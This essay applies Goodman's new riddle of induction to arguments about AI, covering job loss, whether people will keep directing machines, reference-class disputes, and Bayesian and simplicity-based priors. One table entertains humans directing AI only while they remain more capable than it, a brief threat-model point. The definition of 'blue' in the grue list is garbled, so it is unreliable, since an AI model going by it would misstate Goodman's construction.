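# Projectibility and the new riddle of induction: which regularities from past technologies may be projected onto AI

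## The new riddle of induction and what it asks about new technologies

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Any collection of past cases fits many generalizations, which lead to different predictions about the next case. The new riddle of induction, a problem in the philosophy of science, is to say which patterns in the observed cases give any reason to expect more of the same. The philosopher Nelson Goodman set it out in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983), a book that began as lectures at the University of London in 1953. Philosophers call a generalization projectible when its observed instances give reason to expect further ones.

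Arguments about artificial intelligence often depend on a generalization of this sort. In an interview clip that circulated in November 2026, Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, said that human employment will go away and that almost everyone will have to live on government welfare. In *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, the pseudonymous blogger Polemic Paine (2026) replied with examples from history. The Luddites smashed knitting frames, and in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned of unemployment caused by technology. Each time, Paine wrote, people "went off and found something else to do". About nine in ten working Americans farmed in 1790. Fewer than one in fifty do now, and the rest work in other jobs.

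The argument is that new work followed every past technology that took over people's jobs, so new work will follow AI. Schlott (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, moving from the claim that technology has made lives better to reassurance about AI. Even if the history is right in both cases, it is a history of textile frames, railways and tractors. What justifies extending it to AI?

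### Hume's problem and Mill's question

Hume raised the general form of this question in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he asked what leads people from remembered cases to expectations about a new one. People have always found heat together with flame, so when they see a flame they expect heat. Hume argued that if reason produced this expectation, it would have to rely on the principle of the uniformity of nature, which is that cases outside our experience resemble those within it and that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". He found no argument that could establish this principle. A strict demonstration would have to show that the opposite is impossible, but anyone can conceive of nature changing its course. An argument from experience, that the principle will hold because it has held so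 far, already assumes that the unobserved will resemble the observed, which is what it has to prove. Hume concluded that people expect the heat out of habit rather than reasoning.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost nobody before the twentieth century thought that Hume had a sceptical "problem" with induction. The modern view of it as a scandal dates from 1926, when the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad spoke of a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic.

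Hume's problem does little to settle a dispute about AI, because it applies equally to everyone's position. A reader who rejects Paine's argument because the future need not resemble the past must also reject every forecast that extends a trend in AI capabilities, and even the expectation that bread will continue to nourish us.

Granting the uniformity of nature settles very little, because the future resembles the past in some respects and differs from it in others. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives the case of a person who has been under forty on every birthday so far. That unbroken record is no reason for the person to expect to be under forty on the next birthday. Anyone who wants to use the principle has to know already in which respects the future will resemble the past.

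John Stuart Mill saw the difficulty in 1843. He asked why a single instance is sometimes "sufficient for a complete induction", when in other cases a vast number of agreeing instances, with no known exception, do very little to establish a general claim. When a competent chemist reports the properties of a new substance from one sample, everybody expects the next sample to behave in the same way. But one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow in some unexplored region would outweigh all the black crows ever seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives two examples from a bus. If one seated passenger is moving north, all the others are too, and there is no point in checking a second. If one passenger was born on a prime-numbered day of the month, nothing follows about the person in the next seat, and a run of five such passengers would be a coincidence.

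Hume allowed that one careful experiment can be enough to identify a cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained that the experimenter relies on a wider principle, supported by millions of cases, that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects. Experimenters may well think this way, but the principle is useful only to someone who already knows which likenesses matter for the effect in question. Two passengers on the same bus, for example, are alike in a way that matters for their direction of travel but not for their birthdays.

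Paine's record contains a few cases, and counting them will not show whether they resemble the chemist's one good sample or the long run of crows. Adding the telegraph and the spreadsheet would not help either, since Mill's point was that the number of instances does not explain the difference.

### Green and grue

Critics had objected that Hume's appeal to habit explains only why people make the predictions they do, not whether they are justified in making them. Goodman thought that Hume deserved an apology, because describing how people make the inductions they accept is a sensible way to find out what a good induction is. But he found Hume's description too loose, since some regularities in experience produce expectations and others do not, and Hume had not said which. Goodman pointed out that every word his audience had heard from him had come before the final sentence of the lecture,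 and he hoped that they did not expect the same of every word they were still to hear. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," he concluded. Saying that the future will resemble the past is therefore empty unless one specifies in which respects.

Goodman then built up the riddle in steps, the first of which needs no invented words. If a piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some reason to think other pieces do too, so it confirms, to some small degree, the generalization that all copper conducts. But if a man in a certain room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men in the room are. Both inferences have the same form, going from one A that is B to the generalization that all A are B. Goodman called the generalization about copper lawlike and the one about the room accidental. Since they share the same form, the difference must come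 from the particular class term (A) or property term (B).

Goodman's most famous example shows that solving the problem takes much more than a rule against scientific generalizations that refer to particular places and moments. Such a rule might seem to explain what is wrong with "men in this room," since the phrase picks people out by where they are at one moment.

Let t be some future time, say the first moment of 2036. Every emerald examined so far has been green. The word "grue" applies to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. A green emerald that a jeweller examined last week is therefore also grue, because it meets the first half of the definition. A stone does not have to change colour to be grue, although people often misread the definition that way. Last week's emerald will still be green in 2040, and it will still be grue because the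 jeweller examined it before t.

Every emerald truly reported to be green so far can also be truly reported to be grue, so the whole record fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two generalizations make incompatible predictions about an emerald that stays in the ground until 2037. If all emeralds are green, it will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue, because nobody examined it before t. If fitting the instances were enough for confirmation, the evidence would support both predictions equally.

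Everyone expects the emerald of 2037 to be green, and surely they are right. The riddle is to explain why we may project "green" but not "grue", when the emeralds observed so far fit both equally well.

With a suitable word in place of "grue", the same green stones would confirm the prediction that later emeralds will be red, or any other colour. The class term can be manipulated in the same way as the property term. Goodman's example is "emerose", a word for emeralds examined before t and roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far is a green emerald, and is therefore grue. So the evidence fits the generalization that all emeroses are grue, which implies that roses examined after t will be blue, even though the evidence includes no roses. Unless something rules such terms out, any evidence confirms any prediction.

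### Why it does not help that "grue" mentions a time

Most people first object that "grue" is a cheat because its definition contains a date. Goodman considered more than one version of this objection.

The simplest version would disqualify any generalization that refers to a particular time or place. If this includes every generalization that could be restated with such a reference, it disqualifies everything, since "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green". If it includes only generalizations whose wording contains such a reference, it fails to exclude the problem case, "all emeralds are grue", which doesn't mention a date.

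A more careful version looks at what the words mean. Rudolf Carnap, the leading inductive logician of the time, suggested in 1947 that purely qualitative properties are projectible, where a purely qualitative property is one that people can express without naming any particular thing, place or time. "Green" seems to pass this test and "grue" to fail it. Goodman's answer needs a second invented word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. The four words then stand in these relations:

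- Grue: examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue.
- Bleen: examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green.
- Green: examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen.
- Blue: examined before t and blue's counterpart "bleen", or not examined before t and grue.

"Green" can be defined this way because the green things are the grue ones among things examined before t and the bleen ones among all other things. So a person brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to explain "green", just as a person brought up on "green" and "blue" needs one to explain "grue". Whether a word is purely qualitative depends on which words one starts from, so insisting on starting from "green" assumes that "green" is the qualitative word.

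The two speakers do not seem to be entirely on a par. The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out that a person can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but cannot tell whether it is grue. This seems to be a real difference, at least for creatures with eyes like ours, but it is unclear how far it extends. Nobody can see at a glance that displaced workers found other jobs. Establishing that takes records, and somebody has to choose a period over which to count. Most of what people want to project from the history of technology is like this, so a test based on what observers can recognize without knowing the date helps little.

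A good generalization sometimes needs a date. The United States banned lead paint in homes in 1978, so an inspector who has found lead in a hundred houses from the 1950s would be wrong to expect it in a house from 1990. The property to project is "leaded if painted before the ban, and otherwise lead-free", which has much the same form as "grue". It is acceptable because we know why the date of the ban matters, whereas we know of nothing due to happen to emeralds in 2036.

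The lead example suggests that background facts determine which regularities can be projected, and several philosophers have drawn a similar lesson from the riddle. Henderson reports that Elliott Sober, John Norton and Samir Okasha hold that each induction depends on its own factual assumption about its subject, and that no single uniformity principle underlies them all. Goodman instead appealed to entrenchment, which is roughly how much people have used a term in past predictions.

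### Valid predictions and true ones

Goodman wanted to define the difference between valid and invalid predictions, where a valid prediction is one that stands in the right relation to the evidence at the time. He did not offer a way to tell in advance which predictions will come true, and he thought that philosophers should stop asking for "guarantees that we do not have". A valid prediction can be false. Europeans who had only ever seen white swans reasonably predicted that the next swan would be white, and in Australia they were wrong. Someone who bets today that the first emerald dug up in 2037 will be blue, because every emerald examined so far has been grue, is reasoning badly, even if the stone turns out to be blue.

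Paine's argument could also be a good or a poor inference whether plenty of new work turns up or none does. People who have to decide something now can therefore judge whether the inference is valid without waiting decades for the result, and the result alone will not show who was reasoning well in 2026.

Goodman held that a rule for telling valid predictions from invalid ones can be justified in the same way as a rule of deductive logic. Logicians amend a rule when it yields an inference that nobody will accept, and they reject an inference when it breaks a rule that nobody will give up. Goodman admitted that this looks flagrantly circular, but argued that rules and inferences are justified by being brought into agreement with each other, and that no further justification is needed.

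Testing rules of induction against inferences people already accept may or may not satisfy a sceptic, but it works tolerably well for emeralds and copper, because people agree about those cases. Any rule that allows predictions based on "grue" has failed. There is no such agreement about AI, since Lin and Paine differ over the inference that a rule would have to approve or reject. It seems the best anyone can do is find rules that give the right answers in settled cases and then see what they imply for AI.

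### The riddle for technologies

The knitting frame can take the place of the emerald in the riddle. It was a labour-saving technology, a machine for one kind of task, and a machine from an age in which no machine could hold a conversation. The same is true of the steam railway and the combine harvester. "Labour-saving technologies" and "machines for one kind of task" are both perfectly good classes. AI belongs to the first and, on the face of it, not to the second. A generalization about labour-saving technologies therefore applies to AI, but one about machines for one kind of task does not.

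What happened after each invention is just as easy to redescribe. We can say that people who lost their work to machines found other work, or that they moved into work that machines could not yet do. Polemic Paine mentions dog groomers and iPhone repairers among the descendants of the farmers of 1790, and they fit both descriptions. The two descriptions lead to the same forecast for an improved harvester, but to different forecasts for a technology that can do nearly everything people can do. Lin thinks AI could be as good as the top human specialists in nearly all fields by about the end of 2027, and that manual jobs would follow as fast as companies can build robots. If that is right, projecting the first description still leads us to expect new jobs, but projecting the second leads us to expect very few.

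Paine would probably accept neither description as it stands. The post emphasizes people's wants. Its example is the navvies who dug the railway cuttings, who could have predicted the ruin of the coaching inns but would almost certainly have missed the package holiday and the commuter suburb. On this reading, the past cases show that people come to want new things once their old wants are cheap to satisfy, and that work grows up around the new wants. This is a further property that the same cases share. Whether it implies jobs for humans in the case of AI depends on whether people will want the new things from other people, and the example of the navvies is not evidence either way.

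In one respect this is a worse position than the one Goodman described. Everybody knows that "green" is the right word to project for emeralds, and the puzzle is to explain why. With AI, nobody can be sure which description is the right one to project. "Other work" and "work that machines could not yet do" are both ordinary English, neither is defined by reference to a date, and a person who meets only one of them may not notice that there was a choice.

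Either side can be suspected of gerrymandering, that is, of drawing a class or property to get the prediction it wants. A critic may say that "technology" joins looms to language models much as "emerose" joins emeralds to roses, so the record of looms is no guide to language models. But "technologies before AI" also has a suspiciously convenient boundary, and people who stop the generalization there need to justify doing so as much as people who extend it to AI.

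## Stating the generalization and listing its rivals

Arguments from past technologies often begin with a remark such as "we have always stayed in charge of our machines". Such a remark is hard to judge because it leaves open which machines it covers and what being in charge means. The first step is to rewrite it in the form "all A are B", list the past cases, and state which future cases it covers. The second is to write down at least two other generalizations that fit the same past cases but lead to different predictions about AI. The third is to strike out any generalization that already has a counterexample, possibly including the original claim.

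### Writing out the claim

Take the claim that new machines remain tools that people direct, which people often offer as reassurance about AI. Written out, it might look like this:

- Class: machines that were new in their day and came into wide use.
- Property: people go on directing them.
- Past cases: the power loom, the steam locomotive, the automatic telephone exchange, the tractor, the industrial robot and the spreadsheet program.
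- Range: all later machines of this sort, including AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks.

Six cases are not many, but a reader can check them, whereas nobody can check "always". The number also depends on what counts as one case. There are hundreds if every model of loom counts separately, but only one if the whole of mechanization counts as a single event. The range matters because "all machines built before 2000 remained tools" could be true and still imply nothing about AI. Goodman called such a generalization exhausted, meaning it has no unexamined cases left.

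The property is usually the part of the generalization that most needs clarifying. Directing a machine could mean choosing each thing it does, or only deciding what it is for. A landmine explodes without anyone choosing the moment, sometimes decades after the war has ended. That makes it a counterexample on the stricter meaning but not on the looser one, since somebody decided what it was for and where to put it. But the looser meaning makes the claim much less reassuring, because an AI system, like a mine that a farmer steps on, could do a great deal of harm that nobody wanted and still count as a tool that people direct.

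### Rivals that fit the same cases

All the generalizations below are consistent with the six machines.

| Generalization | What it leads one to expect of AI |
|---|---|
| Technologies remain tools that people direct. | People will direct AI. |
| Owners direct the machines that replace skilled workers, and those workers have little say. | A few people will direct AI. |
| Newcomers stay under the direction of those already there, unless the newcomers are more capable overall. | People will direct AI only while they are more capable than it is. |
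| People direct whatever part of the work a machine cannot do by itself. | People will direct less of the work as AI becomes able to do more of it. |

The row about skilled workers comes from narrowing the class. Handloom weavers did not run the mills, and the switchboard operators who lost their jobs to automatic exchanges did not run the exchanges. Other people were in charge of both. These cases look more worrying if AI takes over the work of managers and engineers, because much of their skill is in directing things. They would then be in the weavers' position, and it is not obvious who would take the place of the mill owners.

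The row about newcomers includes cases that don't involve machines. Humans are more capable overall than chimpanzees, and chimpanzees do not direct humans. A loom is better than a weaver at only one thing, so looms fall on the other side of the condition. The generalization has two halves, as "grue" does, but each half here has known instances, whereas nobody has seen an emerald that was grue by being blue. A defender of "technologies" can fairly reply that chimpanzees did not design humans to be useful to them. That difference between the two records might well matter, and neither record includes something that people built and that was more capable overall than they were.

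The last row keeps the class of machines and changes the property. Weavers on early power looms had to stop the loom to replace an empty bobbin. From the 1890s the Northrop loom replaced the bobbin automatically, and each weaver looked after more looms. People directed both looms, and they also did whatever the loom could not. Projecting either regularity gives much the same prediction for a machine that still needs a good deal of help, but for a machine that needs almost none, the first predicts that people will still direct it and the second that they will have almost nothing left to do.

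Anyone can invent endless rivals to a generalization, and most of them deserve no attention. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an example in *The Guardian vs. Induction* (2014), his response to a newspaper article about *Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that predicted the collapse of civilization some time this century. The article argued that the book was right because its curves had matched the real figures for forty years. Alexander replied with a graph from an imaginary 1975 book, *No Limits to Bears*. The graph also matched the record perfectly up to the present, but then showed a catastrophe involving bears from about 2015. It matched the record by continuing a trend, which is easy, and predicted a catastrophe only by abandoning that trend.

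Alexander compared this to grue. He allowed that there might be good arguments for an environmental collapse, but they would need support beyond the curves up to 2014, which fitted steady growth or a soft landing about equally well. Similarly, two centuries of obedient machines are no evidence for a rival that predicts a break when AI arrives. They are not much evidence against it either if the rival implied obedient machines until then. Nobody had a reason to expect the bears, but a rival belongs on the list if somebody can give a reason for the break.

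### Who is gerrymandering?

One rival generalization is "Every technology except AI remains a tool that people direct, and AI does not." The six machines fit it as well as observed green emeralds fit "grue", with the word "AI" in place of the date. But a category of "technology" that includes AI may be no more projectible than "emerose", since sharing a name does not make looms evidence about language models.

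Both sides can improve their position by replacing the name with a feature. Someone who makes an exception of AI might say that machines remain tools as long as they cannot make their own plans. An engineer could have drawn that boundary in 1950 with no particular forecast in mind, and it would apply to any machine that plans, whatever people called it. Someone who includes AI might say that companies build machines to sell, and that buyers will not pay for one that does not do what they want. Looms and language models share that feature, and it would help to explain why people stayed in charge of looms. Either claim could still be wrong, but the two sides can now argue about these features and not just the word "technology".

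### Reference class tennis

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years about which past cases AI belongs with. They started from a finding in psychology that people who forecast a project by imagining its details, which psychologists call taking the inside view, tend to be too optimistic. People often do better with the outside view, which means ignoring the details and asking how a reference class of similar projects went. *Inside/Outside View* (2021), a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

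Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list post that quotes Yudkowsky at length, wanted to apply this method to AI. Yudkowsky had said that no past situation was similar enough. Hanson suggested collecting cases in which someone predicted an event supposedly unlike any other, and counting how often the event happened. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had made up this class after the question arose, when he already had a good idea of what the count would show. He said Hanson might as well use predictions by people whose names end in N. Yudkowsky thought an outside view required being able to look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing. Hanson agreed that people bias their results if they drop cases because of the conclusion those cases support, but he still thought a crude outside view was usually a big improvement on intuition.

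By 2010 there were several reference classes to choose from. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called arguments over which one to use "reference class tennis". A LessWrong contributor called taw had classed belief in a coming "Singularity", roughly a runaway increase in machine intelligence, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, by taw's reckoning, had ever come true. Hanson had classed the event itself with the rare transitions to a faster mode of growth, such as the beginnings of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to argue this way, he would choose the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution. Judging by that class, people who expect things to go on much as before will turn out to have been far too cautious.

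Hanson's class at least allows a numerical forecast. In the figures that Yudkowsky quotes, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. So the doubling time has shrunk by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 60. Dividing 15 years by similar factors gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and three months, and Hanson's own extrapolation was one to two weeks. Three ratios are weak evidence for such a forecast, especially as they compare brain size with population and then with economic output. Even the number of past transitions is uncertain. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that the next would be at least the third, and "perhaps the fifth, depending on how you count".

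Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people trusted the outside view on AI because it works in cases like the students' essays. There the forecaster has plenty of past cases, and they are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. He argued that experiments with essays and Christmas shopping do not show that the invention of farming is a good guide to AI, or that one should stop listening to other arguments after consulting it. In the comments, Hanson denied trying to stop anyone from considering other arguments. He described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum and said that abstractions should be judged by how well grounded they are. He added that Yudkowsky's own abstractions, "intelligence" and "self-improving", needed a track record too.

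I think Yudkowsky was right about the experiments, but his alternative does not escape the riddle.

He preferred to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions. But people learn what causes what from past cases, so a causal claim is also a generalization with rivals. His more useful suggestion was to list the underlying events without the class label and see how much they still seem to imply. For example, a driver controlled the steam in a locomotive, and a clerk typed the figures into a spreadsheet. These facts imply rather little about a machine that makes plans, and the fact that humans came to dominate other apes also seems to imply rather little about it.

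*The Outside View isn't magic* (Armstrong, 2017) describes reference class tennis, in which opponents dispute whether an example belongs in the class, and argues that it ends once somebody has a model that explains the cases. Its example is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for test scores, the schools find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. We understand the mechanism, so we don't need to debate which past policies were similar. We can also tell that the law will fail where the people with a reason to distort the measure have no control over it, which is why a shoe factory will not falsify its sales to shift GDP and sway the central bank.

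Armstrong doubted that any such model would cover Hanson's transitions, since farming and industry each have a decent explanation of their own. A reader replied that changes in how innovations spread might explain several of the transitions together. There is no agreed model of this kind for whether people will go on directing AI, so the dispute over which reference class to use continues.

The term "outside view" has added to the problem, because people began to use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, or distrusting ideas that sound strange. The good results with students' essays lent support to all of these. *Inside/Outside View* records the 2021 advice to drop the term and use more precise ones. When someone has to say "my reference class is new machines since 1760", others are more likely to ask why that class is the right one.

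### Striking out what has already failed

Goodman called a generalization violated when it has a counterexample. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all A, while a claim about most A survives with a somewhat lower rate, so it is important to write down beforehand which claim is meant. Discarding violated generalizations does not help us choose between rivals that agree about every case so far, and all four in the table survive. But it does rule out some claims about computers that recently seemed safe.

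One generalization is that computers take over routine work first. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers replace workers in tasks that people can do by following explicit rules, but make workers more productive at problem-solving and complex communication. Language models now translate, draft letters and answer customers' questions, although nobody has managed to write out explicit rules for doing these things well. People in many offices still do routine work such as copying figures from one form to another.

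The economists had good reason for their view because they understood what computers do. In the offices of 2003, a computer was in practice a machine that followed rules written by a programmer. "Computers" and "machines that follow a programmer's rules" therefore covered nearly the same machines. The evidence fitted a generalization about either, and hardly anybody had reason to notice that there was a choice between them. Companies later built language models, which learn from examples instead. These models violate the generalization about computers, but the one about machines that follow a programmer's rules may still be true.

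The other claim is that machines do not settle famous open problems in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

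Someone might retreat to the claim that machines do not settle famous problems without a mathematician to guide them, which the Riemann proof does not contradict. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People made a similar retreat in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked more cases than anyone could check by hand. They could say that the machine had only done the checking. The narrower claim may be true, but anyone who adds the qualification only after a counterexample needs a reason for it besides avoiding the counterexample.

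Concluding from two cases that every claim about the limits of machines will fail would also be too quick. That is another projection, and anyone who makes it must also count the claims that have held up.

A generalization that was later violated may still have been reasonable to project at the time. In 2015, people had supplied the ideas behind every famous proof on record, and no machine was close to doing mathematical research. Someone who predicted then that the next famous problem would also fall to people was reasoning well, like the Europeans who expected swans to be white. Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, observes that people whose predictions fail often defend them as rational given the information they had. This defense can be an excuse, but one can check it by asking what was known when the prediction was made. The same prediction made in October 2026 would fail that check,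 because the Navier–Stokes solution was by then a month old.

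## Whether probability or simplicity can choose between the rivals

Rivals that survive the search for counterexamples agree about every past case, so we need another way to choose between them. A formal rule would be convenient, because people could apply it to the generalizations and the evidence without knowing anything about emeralds or machines. Two people who disagreed about AI would then only have to agree on the rule. Most hopes for such a rule rest on probability theory or on a preference for simple generalizations.

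### A thousand green emeralds

Bayesian reasoning starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior. When evidence comes in, one multiplies each prior by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a jeweller gives a prior of 0.99 to "all emeralds are green" and 0.01 to "all emeralds are grue", examines a thousand emeralds before t, and finds them all green. Each hypothesis, if true, made this result certain. The new probability that all emeralds are green is therefore

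(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.99

and "grue" keeps its 0.01. A million emeralds would do no more. A second jeweller who started with the two numbers the other way round would still be nearly certain that emeralds first examined in 2037 will be blue.

The emeralds do change the probabilities of "all green" and "all grue" if a third hypothesis predicted their colour less well. Suppose the jeweller gives a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that each emerald is as likely to be blue as green, 0.495 to "all green" and 0.005 to "all grue". Ten green emeralds nearly eliminate the fifty-fifty hypothesis, under which the chance of ten greens was one in 1,024. "All green" rises to about 0.99 and "all grue" to about 0.01. Both probabilities have roughly doubled, so the evidence has confirmed both hypotheses, but the odds between them are still 99 to 1.

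Elliott Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, concluded that "all green" can be more probable than "all grue" after the observations only because it was more probable before them. He was not satisfied with either of the usual accounts of where priors come from. If a prior is only somebody's degree of belief, stating it only reports what that person believes. If it is an objective chance, some chance process must have given emeralds their pattern of colours, but the laws of nature were not selected by a chance process.

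The history of work raises the same difficulty. What happened after the combine harvester was equally probable under "people who lose work to machines find other work" and "people who lose work to machines move into work that machines cannot yet do". A reader who starts at even odds between them will still be at even odds after reading every history of farming. This is true only of rivals that predicted the same things. If one generalization made each past outcome certain and its rival gave each a 90 per cent chance, twenty cases would favour the first by about eight to one. Whether the record can help therefore depends on what each rival would have led people to expect in 1850.

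Sober showed that evidence for a generalization need not be evidence about the next case, although Goodman assumed that it was. In Sober's example, someone fills an urn with 1,000 balls, tossing a fair coin for each to decide whether it is green or red. The chance that all of them are green is one in 2 to the power 1,000. If 250 balls are then drawn and all are green, the chance that the whole urn is green rises enormously, to one in 2 to the power 750, but the next ball is still as likely to be red as green. (Sober has each ball put back, which makes these figures slightly inexact, since a ball already seen may be drawn again.) The generalization became more probable only because 250 of the balls that could have refuted it turned out to be green.

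A record of past technologies could support a claim about AI in this empty way. Each past invention that was followed by new work makes the claim "new work follows every technology, including AI" more probable, because that invention can no longer be a counterexample. This would be true even if looms and tractors had no bearing on AI.

The green emeralds examined so far are evidence about the next one's color only if the two are correlated. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that the examined emeralds will all be green, q the probability that the next one will be green, and c the amount by which the probability of both exceeds p × q. The evidence raises the probability that the next emerald is green only if c is greater than zero. The updated probability exceeds 0.5 only if c is greater than p(1 − 2q)/2. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, c must exceed 0.05.

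Sober suggests that emeralds share a microstructure that determines their colour. Someone who believes this has a reason to expect emeralds to match in colour before examining any. But the belief also covers emeralds still in the ground, so no description of past observations contains it. Scientists call such a set of assumptions a model, and Sober's slogan is "no model, no inference". He compared demanding a justification from past experience and pure reasoning alone to asking which types of butter can cut a diamond.

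### Deciding what to count equally

Carnap hoped that we could get the priors from logic, by listing every way the world could be and treating the possibilities evenly. In notes from a course on inductive logic, Dagli works through the smallest case, with two individuals and one property. The possibilities can be treated evenly in more than one way. We can give equal weight to each complete description of the two individuals, or to each number of individuals with the property (two, one or none), splitting the weight for "one" between the two ways it can happen.

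Suppose the individuals are two emeralds, one examined before t and one examined later, and each is either green or blue. The second method gives different results depending on whether one counts the green emeralds or the grue ones.

| Earlier emerald, later emerald | Equal weight to each description | Equal weight to each number of green emeralds | Equal weight to each number of grue emeralds |
|---|---|---|---|
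| Green, green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Green, blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Blue, green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Blue, blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance that the later one is green if the earlier one is | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the column that weights descriptions equally, nobody can learn anything from experience. In the other two, people learn at the same speed in opposite directions. Carnap's general formula for the chance that the next case has a property, when k of the N cases so far have had it, is

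(k + λ/κ) / (N + λ)

where κ is the number of alternatives (two here) and λ sets how slowly experience outweighs the starting assumption. With λ at 2, a thousand green emeralds give a chance of 1,001 in 1,002 that the next one will be green. Someone who applies the same formula to "grue" gets 1,001 in 1,002 for blue. Statisticians can estimate a number like λ from other groups of cases, as they do in hierarchical Bayesian models, but they still have to say which property they are counting.

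Roberts (2014), in *Again with the Grue!*, thinks we can do without priors and hopes to revive an argument that D. C. Williams published in 1947. The argument relies on the statistical syllogism. If most Swedes are socialists and Petersen is a Swede, then Petersen is probably a socialist, unless we know something that sets him apart, such as his membership of the Stockholm Ayn Rand Society. Williams applied this to samples, arguing that since most large samples closely resemble the population they come from, our own large sample probably does too. Roberts wants to extend the argument to Goodman's problem while treating all predicates equally.

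The statistical syllogism runs into trouble because we know that every emerald in our sample comes from before t. If the date makes no difference to colour, this is harmless and we can project "green". Anyone who wants to project "grue" has to think that the date does make a difference. The syllogism works well once we know whether the date affects the colour of emeralds.

A theorem from computer science seems to offer more. Leslie Valiant showed in 1984 how many examples a learner needs. With a list of H hypotheses, (1/ε) × ln(H/δ) random examples are enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis on the list that fits them all will be wrong about at most a fraction ε of future cases. If the list contains "all green" and a thousand versions of "grue", each with its own date, about a hundred emeralds are enough to be 95 per cent sure that any hypothesis that fits them all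 will be right about at least nine future emeralds in ten.

But the theorem assumes that future cases come from the same pool as the examples, with the same chances. That assumption fails if all the examples come from before t and the future cases from after it. A forecaster who applies the theorem to inventions assumes that AI comes from the same pool as looms and spreadsheets, which is what people disagree about.

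### Counting bits

Perhaps simplicity can justify the priors. One way to make this exact is to count the bits needed to state each hypothesis, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and to halve the prior for every extra bit.

"All emeralds are green" mentions no date, while "All emeralds are green if examined before the start of 2036, and otherwise blue" has to specify one. Specifying one of 1,000 possible dates takes about ten bits, because ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior, the hypothesis with the date gets about a thousandth of the prior of its rival, which seems to answer the riddle.

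The penalty is weaker than it looks, because it applies to each date separately. A thousand hypotheses with a thousandth of the weight each add up to about as much as "all green". A person with these priors is nearly certain that the next emerald will be green, but gives only about even odds that emeralds will stay green past all thousand dates. (Charging a few more bits for having a switch at all would improve the odds somewhat.)

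The choice of language is a worse problem. To people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "all emeralds are grue" mentions no date. To say that all emeralds are green, they have to say that emeralds are "grue if examined before the start of 2036, and otherwise bleen", which adds the same ten bits. By the same rule, they get odds of a thousand to one in favour of blue, which differ from ours by a factor of about a million. Since each pair of words can define the other, counting bits gives no reason to start from our pair.

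The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity sounds as if it should help choose between the rivals. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. According to the theorem, the shortest programs for the same thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, c, which depends only on the two languages. This is because a program in one language also runs in the other with a translator in front of it, and the translator is the same length for every program.

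It follows that if one hypothesis is shorter than another by more than 2c bits in one language, it is also shorter in the other, because changing languages can lengthen the first by at most c bits and shorten the second by at most c. But the "green" and "grue" hypotheses differ by only ten bits, and c is about ten for translation between their vocabularies, so the theorem allows their order to reverse. The theorem also sets no upper limit on c that holds for all languages, because anyone can invent a language in which a favourite theory is a single symbol.

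A computer scientist may reply that this makes grue a problem only in small cases. People who built a whole science in the language of grue could define "green" once, in ten bits, and use the word from then on, so the ten bits would matter less as the science grew. This is a good point about large bodies of theory, but it does not explain why "green" suits the world better than "grue", which seems to be a question about the world and not about words. People who reason from past technologies are also in a small case, because they have a few dozen inventions at most and their rival generalizations differ by a phrase.

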